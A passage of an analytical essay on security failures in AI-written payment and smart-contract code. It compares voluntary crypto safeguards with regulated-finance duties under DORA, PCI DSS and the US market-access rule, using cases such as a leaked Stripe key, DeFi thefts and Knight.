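One reported case shows why reversible payments matter. Recoleta, an automated digest, summarises a founder's account of a vibe-coded start-up that left its secret key for the payment company Stripe in the code sent to visitors' browsers. Somebody copied the key and charged 175 customers $500 each, or $87,500 in all. The founder reported losing only $2,500, in Stripe's fees. That would make sense if the founder refunded everyone, because Stripe keeps its fees after a refund, and at its standard US rate of 2.9% plus 30 cents they come to $2,590 on 175 such payments. A smart contract that paid $87,500 to a stranger would normally have lost all of it. This account is third-hand, so it is weak evidence.

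| Case | Evidence that a model caused the flaw | Financial harm or exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Jerry's Store | Strong: the chat history shows it | Data on 345,000 cards |
| Lovable projects, 2025 | Partial: a model built the applications, but the source of each missing rule is unknown | Transaction records, and a forged payment status |
| Brazilian bank's application | Weak: the owner may have published it by mistake | Internal financial information |
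| Stripe key | Weak: the founder's own account | $87,500 in charges, apparently refunded |

Most of these cases involve small or careless operators, partly because outsiders can see their mistakes. If a large bank's model-written code charged customers twice, the bank would correct the accounts and might have to tell its regulator, but the public may well never learn that a model was involved. The shortage of known failures at large banks is therefore weak evidence that they review such code well.

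### Whether hidden code protects

Even if a smart contract's owner doesn't publish the source code, the compiled code is on the blockchain, where anyone can copy it, decompile it and test attacks offline. A bank doesn't release its server code, so outsiders can only send requests and study the replies, and each attempt may leave a record. Visitors can read any code an application sends to their browser, even if it is obfuscated, so they can extract a secret key stored in it.

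In June 2026 Chainalysis, a firm that traces blockchain payments, linked at least $36.7 million of losses over six months to contracts with unpublished source code (Crowdfund Insider, *AI Is Accelerating Discovery of DeFi and Smart Contract Attack Vectors*).

| Victim | Loss | Flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Truebit | $26.2 million | A calculation exceeded the largest number the program could store and wrapped around, making tokens almost free |
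| Trusted Volumes | $5.9 million | A missing check on who could call a function |
| Aperture Finance | $3.2 million | A missing check on inputs |
| Ekubo | $1.4 million | A failure to verify who was calling back |

Chainalysis counts five protocols, but these four account for the whole total, so the fifth can't have lost much. Chainalysis argues that models have made decompiled code much easier to search, although this doesn't prove that the thieves used models. Keeping source code secret also keeps away white hats and other friendly readers, and bounties often exclude contracts with unpublished source.

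These incidents can't tell us whether unpublished contracts are more dangerous than published ones. DeFi as a whole lost more than $1 billion in the same period, mostly from contracts with published source. Taking the total as exactly $1 billion, and *p* as the share of DeFi's money held in unpublished contracts, the loss per dollar held in them, relative to published ones, was

relative loss = (36.7 / 963.3) × (1 − *p*) / *p*

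| Share of money in unpublished contracts | Relative loss |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3.8 times as high |
| 3.7% | About the same |
| 10% | 0.34 times as high |

Chainalysis's figures don't include *p*. Even if somebody measured it, four incidents are too few for a reliable rate. If such thefts happen independently, four in six months is compatible with a long-run average of between about one and ten per six months. Truebit alone also accounts for 71% of the money stolen. Its contract dated from 2021, and its age may have mattered more than its secrecy, because newer versions of Solidity block that kind of overflow automatically.

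Researchers at ack3 found that auditors had read the exploited version of Ekubo's code. If both counts describe the same theft, the code was closed to the public but open to its auditors, roughly as a bank's code is, and the flaw remained after their review.

Keeping its code secret probably helps a bank more than it helped Truebit, because a thief can't copy the bank's server and quickly test many attacks on the copy. But outsiders who might report a flaw can't do that either, so the bank has to pay for nearly all the code review itself.

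### What financial rules require

Smart-contract owners can choose whether to buy an audit, but many financial firms are legally required to check their code. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, payment firms and others since January 2025. Under it, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024), as published by Springlex (2024), requires firms to review source code using both static testing and dynamic testing, which runs the code. It also requires security testing for systems exposed to the internet.

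Some smaller firms follow a lighter version, which Advisera's *Article 37* reproduces. Before development starts, the part of the business that will use a system must specify and approve what it should do, including its security requirements. The firm must then test and approve the system before its first use and before each change. A firm that follows the rule properly will have something very close to the written specification an auditor needs before a model writes any code.

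DORA also has a substitute for a bounty. Firms that supervisors select must have testers imitate real attackers against their live systems, normally at least every three years. The testers have permission and get paid whether or not they succeed. But unlike a bounty, which is open every day, these tests cover very little of the code written between them.

The card companies set their own rules by contract. Version 4.0.1 of their security standard, PCI DSS, requires a firm that handles card data to review its custom software before release. In a manual review, the reviewer must be someone other than the author, and a manager must approve the result. It isn't obvious who counts as the author when a model wrote the code. If the model does, the developer who prompted it can review the code, but if the developer does, someone else has to. Treating the developer as the author is safer, because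 a developer who gave the model a mistaken instruction is likely to accept code that follows it.

The US market-access rule, which Knight broke, requires brokers to limit their exposure and to block orders that are clearly mistaken or would exceed those limits. Brokers must also document these controls and review them regularly, and the chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule. Such limits suit model-written code because they reduce the damage from mistakes that nobody predicted. Borrowing caps in lending contracts, such as the one Anthias Labs lowered at Moonwell, are a weaker equivalent.

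Knight also shows how a firm can appear to meet such a duty without doing so. Its compliance department concluded in 2011 that its controls satisfied the rule, after checking that the existing ones worked as intended but without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, but it confirmed only that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that it complied, and nobody noticed the difference. In SEC (2013), the regulator announced a $12 million penalty, its first under the rule and less than 3% of what the error had already cost. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review how it developed and deployed software, which resembles the process audits that some contract auditors now recommend.

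The EU also requires financial firms to learn from failures. Under DORA, they must report major computer incidents to their supervisor (Springlex, *Reporting of major ICT-related incidents and voluntary notification of significant cyber threats*, 2022). They must complete a root-cause analysis before submitting the final report, so it covers much of what a good post-mortem would. Firms must also have plans for telling clients and the public about at least the major incidents, according to a summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal site. But a public notice needn't include the full technical account. A supervisor can spot a flaw that recurs in reports from many banks, but programmers at other banks and companies training coding models may never see those reports.

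| Work | For smart contracts | In regulated finance |
|---|---|---|
| Checking code before release | Voluntary audit | Code review and testing under DORA and PCI DSS |
| Inviting attacks | Bounty or contest | Testing by hired attackers |
| Limiting the damage | Caps and emergency stops | Trading limits under the market-access rule |
| Explaining a failure | Voluntary post-mortem | Compulsory report to a supervisor |

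These duties apply to a firm's systems whether people or models wrote them, but they don't help reviewers work faster. Yadav (2026) argues in the American Banker article *AI-assisted code creates new kinds of risk for payment infrastructure* that people can now rewrite payment code faster than they can check its reliability, and that banks and payment processors need new ways to verify changes. A firm that must approve every change can meet the deadline by approving some without reading them, and its records would look the same as if it had read them all.

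The rules apply much less to small applications. A site like Linkable isn't a financial firm, so DORA doesn't cover it. If it sends card numbers straight to Stripe, Stripe takes on most of the duties under the card standard. That protects the card numbers, but the owner still has to make sure that an order marked "paid" has been paid for. Lovable responded to the 2025 flaw by saying that its customers had accepted that responsibility, but many people use such services because they can't program. Dor Zvi, who runs Red Access, told Axios that Zvi's mother builds with Lovable and probably wouldn't think about who should have access to what.
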